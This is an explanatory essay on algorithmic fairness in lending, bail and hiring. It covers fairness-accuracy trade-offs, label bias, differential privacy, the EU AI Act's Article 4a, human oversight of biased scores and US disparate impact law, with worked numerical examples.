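The lender loses 40 units, or one fifteenth of its net value. With the earlier figures of $300 gained and $700 lost, its profit falls by a fifth, from $100,000 to $80,000.

In group A, 60 people who would have repaid no longer get a loan, and 40 who would have defaulted avoid a debt they could not pay. In group B, 40 reliable borrowers get a loan they would previously have been refused. Another 60 people in B borrow and default, which may damage their credit records and leave them facing debt collectors. Whether the change helps B overall depends on how much a loan is worth to the 40 and how badly default hurts the 60. The change also creates a new gap, because the lender now approves 90 per cent of the creditworthy people in B but only 70 per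 cent of those in A.

These figures hold only if the lender can rank applicants more finely than the four scores in the earlier table allow. With only those four scores, the same policy would produce 760 repaid loans and 240 defaults, and the cost would be 80 units instead of 40. The cost of a fairness constraint therefore depends partly on how much the lender knows about applicants near its cut-offs.

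### An estimate from Florida

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured the trade-off between fairness and accuracy for 3,377 defendants in Broward County, using the COMPAS data that ProPublica had collected. Their own model, which did not use race, predicted arrests for violent crime within two years slightly more accurately than COMPAS. They compared several rules that would each detain 30 per cent of defendants. The increases below are relative to a rule that applies a single risk cut-off to everyone, and "low risk" refers to defendants who would have been released under that rule.

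| Constraint | Low-risk share of people detained | Estimated increase in violent crime by people released |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single cut-off would detain Black defendants at more than twice the rate of white defendants (40 per cent compared with 18 per cent). Among people whom police did not arrest for a violent crime, it would detain 32 per cent of Black defendants and 14 per cent of white defendants.

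Detaining a fixed 30 per cent of defendants makes the rules comparable, but a court does not have to detain that share. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that it could raise the cut-off for everyone, collect better data, or supervise risky defendants in the community so that a mistake does less harm.

### When accuracy measures the wrong thing

A loss of accuracy matters only as much as the label the model is trained to predict. Cofone makes this point about AI models in general. The clearest example is the hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness.

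Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, describe an earlier study that trained a model on US mortgage applications from 2019. A fairness method cut the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Approvals rose from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and by about 6 per cent for everyone else. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and by almost 15 points for Black applicants, but it measured how well the model matched lenders' past decisions, not how well it predicted repayment. The data therefore cannot show how many of the extra loans would have gone bad.

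Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make the same objection to estimates of how much accuracy fairness constraints sacrifice in criminal justice, because those estimates rely on arrest records. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a fairness constraint could make the model worse at predicting arrests without making it worse at predicting crime. The evidence of biased arrests is strong for drugs. They cite a survey estimating that Black people make up 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users in the United States but 29 per cent of drug arrests.

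Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion than their title states. They trained models to reproduce COMPAS's high-risk and low-risk labels, added two fairness constraints, and checked the results against two years of rearrest records for 1,244 people. They used a different starting model for each constraint.

| | Demographic parity: before | After | Equalized odds: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
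| Labelled high risk | 300 | 23 | 431 | 219 |
| Labelled high risk, not rearrested | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| Labelled low risk, rearrested | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |
| Correct about rearrest | 74.2% | 65.9% | 76.5% | 75.9% |

The model with demographic parity treats the groups equally by labelling almost everyone low risk, including 607 of 621 Black defendants and 614 of 623 others. It misses 421 of the 441 people who were rearrested, so a judge would learn very little from it. Bias against Black defendants cannot easily explain all 190 additional misses, because 47 of them are people of other races.

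Equalized odds hardly changes overall accuracy, but the model wrongly labels 102 fewer people as high risk and misses 110 more people who were rearrested. Someone who thinks needless detention is worse than a missed rearrest could reasonably prefer that result. However, both constrained models are much more lenient as well as fairer, and a court could also have reduced needless high-risk labels by raising the cut-off for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues separated fairness from leniency by holding the number of people detained constant.

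The objection about labels is also weaker against the 2017 estimates, which counted only arrests for violent crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite research in which the racial make-up of people arrested for violence matched what victims and offenders reported. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that, for assaults and robbery, police were generally more likely to arrest white offenders. This may be because police put less effort into solving the less serious attacks on Black victims. If so, arrest records would understate violence by Black offenders, and correcting the label would widen the measured gap in risk. But the study also found that arrest rates varied greatly by place and type of offence, and it questioned the use of arrests to measure violence.

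Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a fairness constraint could correct too much or too little. Nobody can tell which from the COMPAS data.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) trained models on data with deliberately corrupted labels. Wrong labels harmed fairness considerably more than having too few people from the disadvantaged group, mainly by lowering that group's true positive rate. When labels were even mildly biased, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data altogether was fairer than including it. This is a reason to fix the labels before collecting more records of the same kind.

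Wrong labels also distort measurements of fairness. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that outline objects in pictures, where correct outlines were available for comparison. When the faulty labels made objects too large, the measured gap between groups was 8.28 points, while the true gap was 1.65. When the labels made objects too small, the measured gap was smaller than the true one. A developer who closes the measured gap may therefore increase the real one.

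### Small costs in public programmes

The cost can also be small when nobody disputes the label. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes that could help only some of the people or places in need:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
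- San José, California, had too few inspectors to visit all 4,500 of its apartment buildings and similar properties each year.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out.
- The fourth case was a hypothetical service for 1,000 school projects at risk of missing their funding targets on DonorsChoose, a donation website.

The ordinary models had large gaps in true positive rates. In Johnson County, the model was about 50 per cent more likely to identify white people who would return to jail than others who would, and gaps elsewhere reached 250 per cent. The researchers chose a separate cut-off for each group to equalise these rates, keeping the total number of places fixed. To make the test realistic, they set the cut-offs with older data and applied them to a later period. The gaps shrank substantially, and the positive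 predictive value changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any of the four settings.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity explains much of this. El Salvador's programme would select about 3 per cent of 300,000 students. With so few places, the students just below the cut-off are almost as likely to drop out as those just above it, so exchanging some of them reduces accuracy only slightly. The lender in the example, by contrast, approves half of all applicants and has to exchange people with a 60 per cent chance of repaying for people with a 40 per cent chance. The loss of accuracy may also be larger where the data predict much less well for one group, because that group's cut-off then has to move further.

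When predictions are less accurate for one group, better information about that group can improve both accuracy and fairness. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessment, notes that a trade-off is inevitable only if nobody can improve predictions for the worse-off group. It cites several projects that improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or correcting for bias in existing data.

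### Many models with the same accuracy

Even with the same data and label, a developer usually has a choice of models. Training involves random choices, such as which records to set aside for testing and what order to process the rest in. Two runs can produce models that are equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

Suppose the lender trains a second model. It approves 560 people from A, of whom 460 repay, and 440 from B, of whom 340 repay. As before, 800 loans are repaid and 200 default, but the gap in approval rates is now 12 percentage points instead of 20, at no cost to the lender.

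This is consistent with the proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that there is essentially one best rule for someone who knows every applicant's true risk. A real model only estimates that risk, and many different models can fall short of the best rule by the same amount.

Multiplicity does not guarantee that any of the available models is fair. In Johnson County, Rodolfa and colleagues trained a wide range of models, and every one had a significant racial gap before they adjusted the cut-offs. Choosing the least unequal model would have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

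### Searching for a less discriminatory algorithm

A less discriminatory algorithm is a model that meets the same business need with a smaller disparity, and US law can make a firm liable for failing to adopt one. The simplest search uses chance. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. The developer fixes a training procedure and a minimum level of accuracy.
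2. It trains a model and discards it if it is not accurate enough.
3. It measures the gap in selection rates on data that it did not use for training.
4. It keeps the model with the smallest gap so far and trains another.

Critics in the financial industry object that such a search could continue indefinitely, because the next model might always be better. Hays and colleagues respond with a stopping rule. If training one more model costs c and the developer values each unit of reduction in the gap at b, the developer may stop when the next model's expected reduction is no more than c/b. For example, if a new model costs $50 and the firm values each percentage point of reduction at $5,000, it may stop when it expects the next model to reduce the gap by no more than 0.01 percentage points.

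The gains shrink because a new model helps only if it improves on all the earlier ones. If the models are independent draws, the chance that the next is the best so far is 1 in 11 after 10 models and 1 in 61 after 60. The developer does not know how the gaps vary across all the models it could train, and it can only estimate each gap from a sample. Hays and colleagues therefore provide an upper limit on the expected gain that holds with high probability, even when the developer uses the results to decide when to stop. The developer can show this limit to a court or regulator as evidence that more retraining would achieve little. In tests on credit and housing data, the gain fell to hundredths of a percentage point per model after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10.

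This certificate covers only the training procedure that the firm chose. A bank could retrain the same biased model 100 times and prove that another run would hardly help, without ever trying a different label or adding rent payments to its data. Hays and colleagues recognise this, and suggest that a firm that has exhausted retraining should work on other parts of the system.

In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues at the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, recommend a broader search that compares different types of model before fine-tuning any one of them. Using mortgage data from 2021, they adapt a method in which the lender first defines practical goals, such as wider access to loans and less harm to minority borrowers. The lender then plots how each type of model performs on these goals and chooses among the models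 openly. This is cheap enough for a small firm, but someone still has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another. The group also reports that an earlier project changed how mortgage models were trained and reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13 per cent without losing accuracy.

### What an outsider can show

A rejected applicant who suspects that a better model exists is much less able than the developer to show it. Training a rival to a large commercial model takes money, expertise and data, and the company may refuse to share its model or data because they are trade secrets. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose a way to show that a better model exists without building it.

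Their method estimates a frontier, the lowest prediction error a model could achieve at each size of gap in selection rates. If the company's model lies well above this curve, it could have had a smaller gap with the same error. Tracing the curve directly would require training many models as large as the company's, so Cen and colleagues derived a formula for how the frontier changes with model size and the amount of training data. An auditor can train as few as seven small models, fit the formula to them, and use it to estimate the frontier for the large one.

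The auditor needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of how large the company's model and training dataset are. The company would have to supply most of this, but it could keep the model itself secret.

So far the method handles only demographic parity and one measure of error. Cen and colleagues tested it on artificial data, where the formula worked even when some of its assumptions did not hold. A court would probably want to see it succeed on real hiring or lending data before relying on it. The formula gives an upper limit on the lowest possible error, so a model on the curve might still have a better alternative.

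### Levelling down

A fairness measure that requires equality does not specify whether the worse-off group should gain or the better-off group should lose. The lender could equalise approval rates by cutting A's approvals from 600 to 400 and leaving B's at 400, which philosophers call levelling down. Most of the 200 people it turned away would have repaid, and nobody in B would be better off.

Equality can even make both groups worse off. Suppose the lender approves half of each group by lottery, which satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. The share of creditworthy people who get a loan then falls from 80 to 50 per cent in both groups, and defaults rise from 200 to 500. Cofone argues that equalized odds cannot conflict with accuracy because it is a requirement about accuracy. The lottery is a counterexample, since equalized odds requires only that accuracy be equal across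 groups, however low it is.

The levelling-down objection applies when a policy harms one group without benefiting the other, as when a hospital makes its predictions worse for one group of patients to match its poor predictions for another. It does not apply when the lender approves 500 people from each group, because B gains the 100 loans that A loses. Cutting A's loans could also help B indirectly, for example if people from both groups were bidding for the same houses.

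A lender can guard against this by setting a minimum standard instead of requiring equality. It might aim to approve at least 80 per cent of the creditworthy people in every group, with a limit on defaults so that it cannot approve everyone. If it fell short for group B, it would have to collect better data or lend to more people in B. Turning away reliable borrowers from A would not help it meet the target. But a minimum still allows unequal approval rates above it, such as 80 per cent in B and 95 per cent in A, which someone who values equality for its own sake would consider unfair.

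## Does fairness conflict with privacy, transparency and human oversight?

A lender that promises to approve 80 per cent of the creditworthy people in every group can check whether it has done so only if it knows which group each person belongs to. Many lenders do not know, and for some loans the law forbids them to ask. A lender can remove part of this conflict between fairness and privacy by handling the data differently. The same is true of fairness's conflicts with transparency and human oversight.

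### Ways of learning an applicant's group

The most direct way for a lender to learn applicants' ethnicity or disability status is to ask. It can put the questions on a voluntary form, promise to use the answers only to test for bias, and hide them from the staff who decide on loans. But people who refuse to answer may differ from those who agree. If applicants who expect discrimination leave the form blank, the lender will measure its approval rates mostly among people who trust it.

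Veale and Binns (2017), in *Fairer Machine Learning in the Real World*, proposed that a trusted third party collect applicants' protected characteristics and check a firm's model for discrimination, so that the firm never sees this data. Applicants would have to trust the third party, and someone would have to fund it.

Encrypted computation reduces the trust required. Suppose each applicant writes 1 if they belong to group B and 0 if they belong to group A, then splits the number into two random parts, such as 37 and −36 for a 1. The lender gets one part and an auditor gets the other. Each adds up its parts for the people the lender approved, and the sum of the two totals is the number of approved applicants from B. Neither learns any individual's group unless they secretly pool their parts.

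Many American lenders and regulators estimate race from surname and address instead. Suppose 60 per cent of people with the applicant's surname belong to B, and the applicant's neighbourhood contains 1 per cent of all members of B and 4 per cent of all members of A. The odds that the applicant belongs to B are 0.6/0.4 × 1/4 = 0.375, or a probability of 27 per cent. The calculation assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to where people live.

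Errors in these estimates can shrink or inflate a measured gap. Suppose the lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from A and 400 of 1,000 from B, and the method puts 200 people from each group in the wrong one.

| | True groups | Errors unrelated to approval | Errors related to neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, A | 60% | 56% | 68% |
| Approval rate, B | 40% | 44% | 32% |
| Gap | 20 points | 12 points | 36 points |

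In the last column, the misplaced members of B live in prosperous areas where most people belong to A, and the lender approves 160 of the 200. The misplaced members of A live in poorer areas, and the lender approves 80 of them. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) tested a method of this kind on US mortgage applications in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, using location alone. Assigning people to a group whenever their probability of belonging to it passed a cut-off generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the cut-off. Weighting each person by that probability tended to understate the gap.

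Inferring applicants' ethnicity does little for their privacy. It saves them from answering a question, but it leaves the lender with a guess they never agreed to and cannot easily correct.

### Differential privacy and small groups

Even a total can give someone away. If a branch approved one loan last week, the number of its approved applicants from B reveals that person's group. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee against this kind of leak, which a firm achieves by adding random noise to its results. A procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record, and any set of results S:

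P(M(X) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(X′) ∈ S) + δ

Differential privacy makes the results almost equally likely whether or not the data include a particular person, so they reveal little about that person. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If δ is zero, one person's record can make a result at most about 11 per cent more likely when ε is 0.1, but up to about 22,000 times as likely when ε is 10.

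One standard way to publish a count is to add random noise that averages 1/ε in size, or 10 people when ε is 0.1. Noise of that size would change an approval rate by about 1 percentage point in a group of 1,000 and by 50 points in a group of 20. The noise must be equally large in both groups because it has to hide any one person in either. No better design removes this conflict, so the lender needs either more people in the small group or weaker privacy.

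Developers can also train a model with differential privacy to keep people from working out from the finished model who was in the data. In ordinary training, each record produces a small correction to the model. Private training limits the size of each correction and adds noise to the total. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that this reduces accuracy most for rare groups. They took a standard collection of handwritten digits and cut the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500.

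| | Accuracy on 8s (rare) | Accuracy on 2s (common) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97% | 99% |
| Private training (ε = 6.23) | 77% | 98% |

A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the model depended heavily on each of them. At first, the corrections from 8s were also about four times as large as those from common digits, so the limit cut them the most. With the limit but no noise, accuracy on 8s was 93 per cent. The researchers saw the same pattern with photographs of darker-skinned people and tweets in African-American English, both of which were rare in the training data.

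Later results are more mixed. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) trained private models on six datasets with ε = 5. Private training lowered overall accuracy on all six but significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on only four. A wider accuracy gap did not always come with a wider gap in approval rates or error rates. Some earlier researchers had blamed the unfairness on reusing settings chosen for ordinary training. Choosing new settings improved accuracy on every dataset, but it narrowed the accuracy gap on only three and removed the extra unfairness on only one. Trying out many settings also leaks some private information.

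A group's size does not fully predict how much accuracy it loses under private training. In *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026) trained image generators privately on photographs of faces, trained classifiers on the generated faces, and tested them on real photographs. In a dataset labelled by race, sex and age, with the privacy parameter ε set to 10, rarer groups lost considerably more accuracy, and the correlation between a group's share of the data and its loss was −0.73. But people aged 20 to 29 and Latino people also lost more than 20 per cent, although each group made up over 15 per cent of the data. In a second dataset, a group's rarity made little difference to its loss.

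When ε was 1, the correlation in the first dataset disappeared, probably because the classifiers were by then little better than guessing and no group had much accuracy left to lose. Demelius and colleagues cite an earlier study in which very strong privacy made groups more equal in the same way, by levelling accuracy down.

One common remedy is to train the model on public data first, so that it has less to learn from the private records. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves that the benefit shrinks as the public data become less like the private data, and that public training can even make the final model worse. People who are poorly represented in public datasets may therefore benefit least. Privacy protection can also be unequal. According to *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025), groups that contribute more to training face a higher risk of leaks, though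 a modified training method narrowed this difference in all but one of the paper's tests.

A lender can calculate its approval rates exactly on data with restricted access, and add noise only if it publishes the results.

### Article 4a of the EU's AI Act

European data protection law generally forbids firms to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a bank can compare its treatment of men and women without a special exemption. The original AI Act of 2024 made an exception to this ban for bias testing, but only for providers of high-risk systems, which include most software for hiring and credit scoring. A provider is roughly whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, so the exception did not cover firms that only use a system, called deployers.

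The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that exception with a wider one, Article 4a. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The legislators reasoned that deployers can also cause bias, and that bias arises in systems outside the high-risk category too. Their example is a tool that scores applications for public permits.

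Providers of high-risk systems may now use special-category data for the bias checks that the Act already requires of them. Deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of any other AI system or model, may use such data to look for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. In both cases the processing must be "strictly necessary" and meet six conditions:

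- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The firm puts technical limits on reusing the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the firm controls and documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
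- The firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The firm's records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

These safeguards create difficulties. The ban on access by other parties is hard to reconcile with sending ethnicity data to a trusted third party for testing, though encrypted computation might comply because nobody receives readable data. A bank that deletes the data after fixing a bias will have to collect them again to check whether the bias has returned. Guessing ethnicity from surnames probably doesn't avoid the rules, since the guess can itself count as special-category data.

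According to the National Law Review, the European data protection authorities asked in January 2026 that the use of such sensitive data remain strictly necessary, narrowly defined and well protected. The final text largely follows that advice. The European Disability Forum objects in a briefing (EDF, 2026) that the reform makes it easier to process sensitive data about people who already face discrimination, when it should have placed stronger duties on developers and users. The second part of that complaint is hard to answer, because Article 4a expressly creates no obligation to test for anyone except providers of high-risk systems. A bank that buys its credit model may now check how the model treats ethnic minorities, but the article does not require it to.

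### The end of yearly workforce reports in the United States

The United States has moved towards collecting less demographic data. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report every year how many men and women, and how many people of each race, they employ in each job category. Greene's *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (2026) reported in July that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had voted 2–1 to propose ending this requirement. On 8 December 2026, the commission voted 2–1 to end it, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

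The EEOC (2026) based its proposal mainly on concerns other than privacy. It argued that making employers classify workers by race requires a compelling justification under the US Constitution, and that collecting the figures from every large employer, even those facing no allegation, is too broad to meet that standard. It also argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate against people who do not belong to a minority, and that they cost more than they are worth. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the commission, told NPR that some companies had used the figures to set diversity targets and then hired or promoted people based on race or sex.

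Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against, replied: "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." The commission can still demand figures from an employer it is investigating. But the reports were often among the first things investigators looked at, and Karla Gilbride, the commission's former general counsel, expects that choosing which employers to investigate will now take longer.

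The reports were never very useful for testing a hiring algorithm, because they counted a company's employees and not the applicants it rejected. Federal guidelines on employee selection separately require employers to keep demographic records, and DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, noted in July that the proposal did not change those rules. The greater loss is in detecting discrimination, because an investigation usually starts with a complaint, and an applicant rejected by software may never learn that it rejects people like them more often.

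### Are simple models fairer?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that making a model simpler can make it less fair, although people often expect simple models to be fairer because anyone can inspect them. A simple model, in their sense, groups applicants by a few features, ignores the rest, and gives everyone in a group the group's average score, as a short decision tree does.

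Suppose a lender has 200 applicants with thin credit files, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and can afford to lend to 40 of them. In group A, 60 people have good rent records, and in group B, 40 do. Of those with good rent records, 80 per cent would repay, compared with 40 per cent of the others. A model that uses only credit files gives all 200 the same score, so the lender has to draw lots among them.

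| What decides who gets the 40 loans | Expected repayments | Loans to B |
|---|---|---|
| Credit file | 24 | 20 |
| Credit file and group | 25.6 | 0 |
| Credit file and rent record | 32 | 16 |
| Credit file, rent record and group: B's good payers first, then a lottery among everyone else | 32 | 40 |

The second row illustrates one of the two theorems. When the lender ignores rent records, group membership helps predict repayment, because 64 per cent of A's applicants would repay and only 56 per cent of B's. This gives a profit-seeking lender a reason to prefer A. That reason disappears if the lender looks at rent records, since a good payer from B is as likely to repay as one from A.

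The other theorem shows that for any simple model, some more complex model is at least as good on both accuracy and the disadvantaged group's share, however many people the lender approves, and strictly better on both for some number of approvals. The model in the last row is an example. With 120 loans instead of 40, it would yield an expected 76 repayments and give B 70 loans, compared with 72 and 60 for a lottery among all 200 applicants. The model in the third row does not qualify, because with 40 loans it gives B fewer than that lottery does. So the theorem does not show that adding features helps the disadvantaged group. The improvement here comes from treating people with identical records differently because of their group, which the law often restricts.

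The proofs depend on several assumptions:

1. Among people with the same full set of features, group membership makes no difference to the outcome.
2. The better the features, the more heavily the advantaged group is represented. Here A outnumbers B by 60 to 40 among good payers, and B outnumbers A by 60 to 40 among the rest.
3. Different sets of applicants do not happen to have exactly the same average outcome.
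4. The score for each cell is its true average.

The first assumption is the most doubtful. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black and White patients with the same predicted costs were not equally ill. The fourth assumption can also fail, because a complex model trained on few records may learn chance patterns in the data, which is one reason developers choose simpler models.

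Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in US laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after such laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see applicants' records relied more on race.

### Explaining a refusal

A lender can also keep its complex model and explain each decision separately. It may resist because it fears that rivals will copy the model or that applicants will learn to game it. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the fear of copying in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check found her credit inadequate. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that result.

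The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Telling her how much different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If the agency considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot decide in advance that trade secrets always take priority.

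This removes much of the conflict between explanation and secrecy, because an applicant rarely needs the formula. The bank could tell the woman who scored 0.74 that she would have reached 0.80 with €2,000 less debt, and a competitor would learn very little from that.

Gaming is more serious for some features than for others. Applicants who pay off debts because the bank has told them that debt lowers their score become safer borrowers. Those who close an unused credit card because the model happens to reward it raise their score without changing their risk. Applicants who can afford advice will probably find such tricks first, so keeping them secret has some value for fairness as well as profit. The better remedy is to stop using features that people can change without changing their risk.

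Individual explanations, however well worded, also cannot show whether a rule affects groups unequally. The bank could truthfully tell 400 people that it refused them because of short credit histories, and none of them would discover that this rule turns away one ethnic group at twice the rate of another. Only a comparison across applicants would reveal that, and it requires the data on ethnicity.

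### Do people correct a biased score?

Human oversight makes decisions fairer only if people overrule the unfair ones. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, doctors barely changed the racial make-up of the patients enrolled, and recent experiments are not much more encouraging.

For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an ordinary AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias, but their own prejudices still influenced their decisions. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests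 before fairness.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. Some followed biased advice even when they thought it was poor. The bias therefore came from the software, and giving people the final say did not remove it.

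Human overrides can reduce the racial disparities that an algorithm would otherwise produce. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9 points, although the smaller gap does not prove that they picked the right families to investigate.

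In Kentucky, overrides had the opposite effect. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examines a reform that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The recommended default for defendants with moderate scores was release without a cash payment, but judges were more likely to override it for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

The workers in Allegheny County had information that the participants in the experiments lacked, including what the caller had reported. They told the researchers that they looked at the whole case and allowed for known weaknesses in the algorithm. This suggests that oversight works better when the reviewer knows something relevant that the model does not. A loan officer who sees only the score and the application form the model used has little basis for disagreeing, except personal opinion.

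An employer or lender can design for this by having reviewers form their own view before they see the score, and by telling them what the model leaves out. Discretion will always leave some room for prejudice, so the employer or lender should also compare how often reviewers override the score for each group, and in which direction. In Europe, comparing overrides by ethnicity would again have to meet the conditions of Article 4a.

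## What does United States law prohibit?

Congress has passed separate anti-discrimination laws for employment, housing, credit and programmes that receive federal money, and these apply whether a person or a computer makes the decision. No federal statute deals specifically with automated discrimination. An employer whose reviewers override a score more often for one race could face two kinds of lawsuit. If the reviewers turned people down because they were Black, that would be disparate treatment. If they applied a neutral rule to everybody, such as requiring a degree, and it excluded more Black applicants than white ones, that could be disparate impact. Since April 2025, the federal government has been abandoning disparate impact in all four fields, though its agencies cannot repeal a statute or overrule a court.

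### Disparate treatment

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can break this rule without hostility, and accurate statistics are no defence. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required larger pension contributions from women because women live longer on average. In *City of Los Angeles, Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted the statistic but held the practice illegal, because Title VII protects individuals and many women die younger than the average man.

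The ban on disparate treatment resembles fairness through unawareness, the rule that a decision should not use protected characteristics. But disparate treatment also depends on why an employer chose a feature. If an employer screens by postcode to keep Black applicants out, that is disparate treatment, although its model never uses race. It is not disparate treatment if the employer uses postcode only because distance from work predicts who will quit, even if the model rejects exactly the same people. There is usually no hidden purpose behind discriminatory software, so lawsuits about it rely mainly on disparate impact.

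### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

Disparate impact began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The power company required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded more Black workers than white ones. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that Congress had aimed Title VII at the "consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". An employer could defend a practice by showing that it was a business necessity, meaning that it was related to job performance.

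Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, the Court examined how an employer can prove that connection. A paper mill had compared workers' test scores with rankings by their supervisors. The Court rejected the study because nobody could tell what criteria the supervisors had used. The same objection applies to a hiring model trained on supervisors' ratings.

*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made these cases harder to win. At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most cannery workers were nonwhite and most people in the other jobs were white. The Court held that this imbalance was not enough, and that workers had to identify the specific practice that caused it. It also held that once an employer offered a business justification, the workers had to disprove it.

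Congress reversed the second holding in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII and made employers prove their justifications. Workers must still identify a specific practice, unless the elements of a decision process can't be separated for analysis. In that case, they may challenge the whole process as one practice. This exception could matter a great deal for a model that combines hundreds of features.

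### The three-step test

A disparate impact case under Title VII now proceeds as follows:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

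The lender with groups A and B can illustrate each step, although Title VII covers jobs and not loans. It approves 60 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B. For such gaps in employment, federal agencies use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that four agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's ratio is 40/60, or 67 per cent. To reach 80 per cent, the lender would have to approve 480 people from B instead of 400.

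The rule of thumb does not account for sample size. An employer that hires three of five men and two of five women also has a ratio of 67 per cent, but chance could easily explain it. An employer that hires 50 per cent of 10,000 men and 46 per cent of 10,000 women has a ratio of 92 per cent, but that gap would almost never arise by chance. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance. The ratio also depends on whether it compares acceptances or rejections. If 95 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B pass a background check, the ratio of pass rates is 84 per cent, which satisfies the rule, but the check rejects people from group B four times as often.

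Step one resembles demographic parity because it starts from unequal selection rates, but the plaintiff must also trace the gap to a practice. Courts also prefer to compare people who have the basic qualifications for the job, which is closer to the variant of demographic parity that compares people with similar characteristics. They judge qualifications from facts available when people apply, before anyone knows who will repay a loan. If "qualified" instead meant "would repay", step one would become equal opportunity, and the lender would have no gap, because it approves 80 per cent of creditworthy people in both groups.

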